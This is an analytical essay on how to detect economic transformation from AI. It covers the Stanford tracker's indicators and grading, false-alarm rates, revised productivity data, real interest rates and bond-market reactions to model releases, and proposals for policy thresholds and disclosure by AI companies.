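The lab first fits a straight-line trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. Before fitting, it converts shares to a scale with no upper or lower limit, since a share must lie between 0 and 100 percent. It also estimates how long departures from the trend typically last, because a year of high growth may make another one more likely.

The lab next simulates what could have happened after 2019 without a transformation. It generates an artificial history from the fitted trend and its usual fluctuations, fits the same kind of model to that history, and continues the series past 2019. Repeating this gives a range of outcomes that allows for ordinary fluctuations and errors in the fitted trend. The lab then compares the indicator's actual one-year average with the one-year averages in the simulated paths.

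| Where the actual figure falls among the simulated paths | Grade |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile or lower | Contradictory evidence |
| Between the 20th and 80th percentiles | Neutral |
| From the 80th to just below the 95th percentile | Mild evidence |
| 95th percentile or higher | Strong evidence |

The simulated paths fluctuate around the trend's 2010 value instead of continuing the trend from before 2020, which makes a large difference for any series that was already rising. Suppose an income share rises by 0.3 percentage points a year and its trend stands at 38 percent in 2010. The trend would reach 42.8 percent by 2026. If 95 percent of the simulated paths are below 41 percent, the tracker reports strong evidence of transformation, even though the share is rising at the same rate as in the 1990s.

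The lab chose this baseline so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. It also wanted series that had been falling to regain a higher level before they counted. This makes sense if AI continues a process that began with earlier computers, because a test that subtracted the old trend could miss a gradual transformation. But an indicator can then be graded "strong evidence" because it is high compared with 2010, even if its trend didn't change when generative AI arrived. Publishing a second grade, measured against the continued trend, would show readers whether the trend had changed.

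### The readings for July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the tracker had two strong readings, four mild ones and six neutral ones.

| Indicator | Evidence | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continues its long rise |
| Software and research as a share of private business assets | Strong | Continues its long rise |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
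| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
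| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly lower |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Near its average |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It had reached much the same conclusion from the May readings in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), of which three were mild and seven neutral. The difference is due to the real interest rate, which the lab had graded neutral in an earlier edition of the tracker.

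The verdict seems right, because output and productivity growth, the indicators closest to the definition of explosive growth, are both neutral. Most of the evidence comes from series on what kind of assets firms own and who receives the income. Heavy investment in computers and software could produce the same pattern without yet raising output much. Information equipment's share of all equipment also fell from 2000 to 2015, so its recovery only returns it to a level reached during the dot-com era.

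### How often the tracker would raise a false alarm

Suppose nothing has changed since 2010 and the lab's model of ordinary fluctuations is correct. Each indicator then has a 5 percent chance of giving a strong reading by luck. If the 12 indicators are independent, the chance of at least one strong reading is

1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46,

or 46 percent. The same reasoning gives the chances of other results.

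| Result if nothing has changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one strong reading | 46% |
| At least two strong readings | 12% |
| At least one mild or strong reading | 93% |
| At least six mild or strong readings | 2% |

One strong reading is therefore almost useless as a warning. Six indicators showing at least mild evidence, as in July, would be much harder to explain by chance if the indicators were independent, but they are not. Software investment affects all three information-capital series, and output growth usually rises and falls with productivity growth, so several readings can be high for the same reason.

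The calculation also tests the wrong alternative to AI for the two series with strong readings. It tests whether luck explains their high levels, and luck is a poor explanation. But capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were both rising before generative AI existed, so something other than AI could explain them. Although the July readings are good evidence that the US economy has changed since 2010, they are weak evidence that AI caused the change.

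Checking the indicators repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If each year's result were independent, the chance of at least one false strong reading within five years would be about 95 percent. The lab could limit the chance of a false strong reading in any single year to 5 percent by raising its threshold from the 95th to the 99.6th percentile. But with only 23 years of data before 2020, nobody can accurately estimate how rare such an extreme reading is, and a threshold that high would miss many real changes.

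A better safeguard would be to require certain indicators to rise together, such as productivity growth and capital's share of income. Neither is specific to AI, since productivity growth rose during the IT boom of the 1990s and capital's share has risen for decades. But if the two were independent, both would give strong readings by chance only once in 400 cases. The theory behind the tracker also implies that they should rise together, so the combination is more informative than any two indicators picked after the fact.

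### Late and revised figures

Even a well-designed test depends on official statistics, which are published with a delay and then revised. In February 2026, economists drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same figures. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation. Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the latest jobs report showed an AI productivity take-off had begun.

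A large upward revision soon changed some minds. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains seen in studies of individual firms and workers were not yet visible in national data. In March 2026 Imas added that the revised figures did show signs of these gains, and that Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson. Using later figures, The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, put productivity growth only slightly above its 2004–2019 trend and noted that it had looked better a few quarters earlier.

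Anyone who acted on the March figures would have had reason for doubt within the year. Waiting for several years of revised data would avoid that mistake, but might be too slow. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and AI's contribution to growth is 0.1 percentage points this year and doubles every year.

| Years from now | AI's contribution to growth, in points | Total growth |
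|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 8.4% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 27.6% |

A rule that requires growth to average at least 5 percent over two years is met only at the end of year 6. Growth then reaches 14.8 percent in year 7 and passes Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold in year 8. If the first reliable figures took another six months to appear, there would be about a year's warning before growth passed 20 percent. Had AI's contribution risen by only 0.1 points a year, the delay from the two-year requirement would hardly have mattered, since growth would have taken about 30 years to reach 5 percent.

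### Interest rates as a forecast of growth

Productivity statistics record what has already happened, while bond prices depend on what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore proposes using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to forecast transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Interest rates also rise if people expect AI to cause human extinction, because they have no reason to save for a future they won't see.

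Share prices are harder to interpret. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would make them worthless.

For a simple estimate of how large the effect on interest rates could be, we can assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without transformative AI.

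| What investors expect | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth jumps to 30% a year after five years, for certain | about 13 percentage points |
| A 10% chance of that jump | about 0.7 points |
| A 10% chance of extinction within ten years | about 1.1 points |

If interest rates are only a few percent, investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, though they may give it a modest chance. Rates also can't show whether investors expect great wealth or disaster.

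Using data from inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. They found similar results with inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. None of the four countries with bond data grew at close to 30 percent a year in the period studied, so applying the relationship to AI means extrapolating far beyond those data.

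Saving might also respond differently to AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought desirable new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accumulate wealth because it will be strategically valuable once transformative AI arrives. They therefore accept lower returns on productive capital, but interest rates in the model still rise well before any breakthrough.

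### How bond markets have responded to AI

So far, interest rates have mostly fallen rather than risen after AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Rates on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

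To check whether the fall in rates was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bonds, the fall remained statistically significant over 15 trading days on each side of a release, but not over 30. They also split the releases by whether forecasts on the website Metaculus for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. Rates fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner.

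In the simplest economic model, a fall in rates means investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. It would be strange for good news about AI progress to lower these expectations, although investors might think AI will benefit only a few people. Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations, including that good news about AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of their gains and want safe assets, which would lower rates even if expected growth rose.

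Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a fiscal explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, to the value of US government debt. Part of the effect comes from lower expected inflation, which can't explain why rates on inflation-protected bonds also fell. Another part comes from investors demanding less compensation for risk, which could affect both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds.

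The type of model may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found that rates rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones.

The tracker's mild reading for interest rates is hard to attribute to AI. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Over the three-day periods around AI releases, however, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings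 for none of it. Expectations about AI could still have raised rates gradually on other days, but the study leaves most of the increase unexplained.

Neutral rates have also risen since 2019 in all eleven advanced economies that Haver Analytics covers. This suggests the cause isn't specific to the United States, though expectations about AI could affect all eleven through world capital markets.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about the direction of AI's effect on interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, which would raise the natural interest rate, and he has slightly raised his estimate of it. Chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates at least for a time.

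Economists' forecasts suggest modest optimism at most. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that their median forecast for annual productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. The long-run real interest rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent. Neither figure is close to what investors would expect if explosive growth were likely soon.

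### What a workable rule would need

A government or company that wants to act when AI becomes dominant has to settle in advance what to measure, what number counts, how long the change must last, how to show that AI caused it, and who decides. Existing thresholds leave some of these questions open.

| Threshold | Measure | Number | Duration | Link to AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's singularity | Output growth | 20% a year | Not specified | Not required | Not specified |
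| A strong reading on Stanford's tracker | Any of 12 series | 95th percentile | One-year average | Not required | The Stanford lab |
| Windfall Clause | One company's profit | For example, 1% of world output | One year | Covers AI companies that sign | Company accounts would show it |
| OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing | A rival project's chance of building AGI | Typically above 50% | Success within two years | Part of the definition | OpenAI |

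Only the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's promise call for anyone to act when a threshold is crossed. The Windfall Clause's profit threshold is easier to check, but a company could reach it through profits unrelated to AI. OpenAI's promise, which the company has since dropped, depended on OpenAI's own judgement of a rival.

Showing that AI caused a change is the hardest requirement. A government could compare industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, and count the threshold as crossed only if productivity rises faster in the first group. Highfill and Samuels found that the choice of groups can change the result greatly, so the government would have to choose them beforehand. It would also have to separate the effects of using AI from those of building data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) has proposed a set of public indicators for that purpose.

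Evidence from inside AI companies could provide an earlier warning. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Ajeya Cotra suggests tracking the fraction of changes to a company's code that AI both writes and reviews, with hardly any human involvement. Cotra also wants companies to publish their best internal test scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, whether or not they release a new model. Otherwise a company could keep a much stronger system secret while its public products improved slowly.

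Companies may resist publishing such figures. They could report them in confidence to a government agency, as banks do to a central bank, but Cotra doubts that a small agency without enough technical staff could interpret them quickly or convince the public to act. Publication would let outside researchers check the evidence, which matters while nobody is sure which indicators to watch. The parties to a rule should not decide whether its threshold has been crossed, as the conflicting interests of OpenAI and Microsoft over AGI showed.

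US policymakers are still working on the measures. SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work* presents the preliminary findings of a task force whose leaders include Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner. SCSP, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, runs the task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The task force warns that employment and productivity figures lag behind changes in work, and it calls for new kinds of data. It also argues that the country can't wait for certainty before acting, but leaves its policy recommendations to a final report due later in 2026.

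Acting before the evidence is certain is easier to justify when the action is easy to reverse. A government could respond to a first, uncertain signal by collecting more data or preparing a benefit scheme, and require stronger evidence before changing the tax system. Setting a separate threshold for each step would limit the harm from a false alarm while letting the government start responding to a real change without waiting several years for revised statistics.
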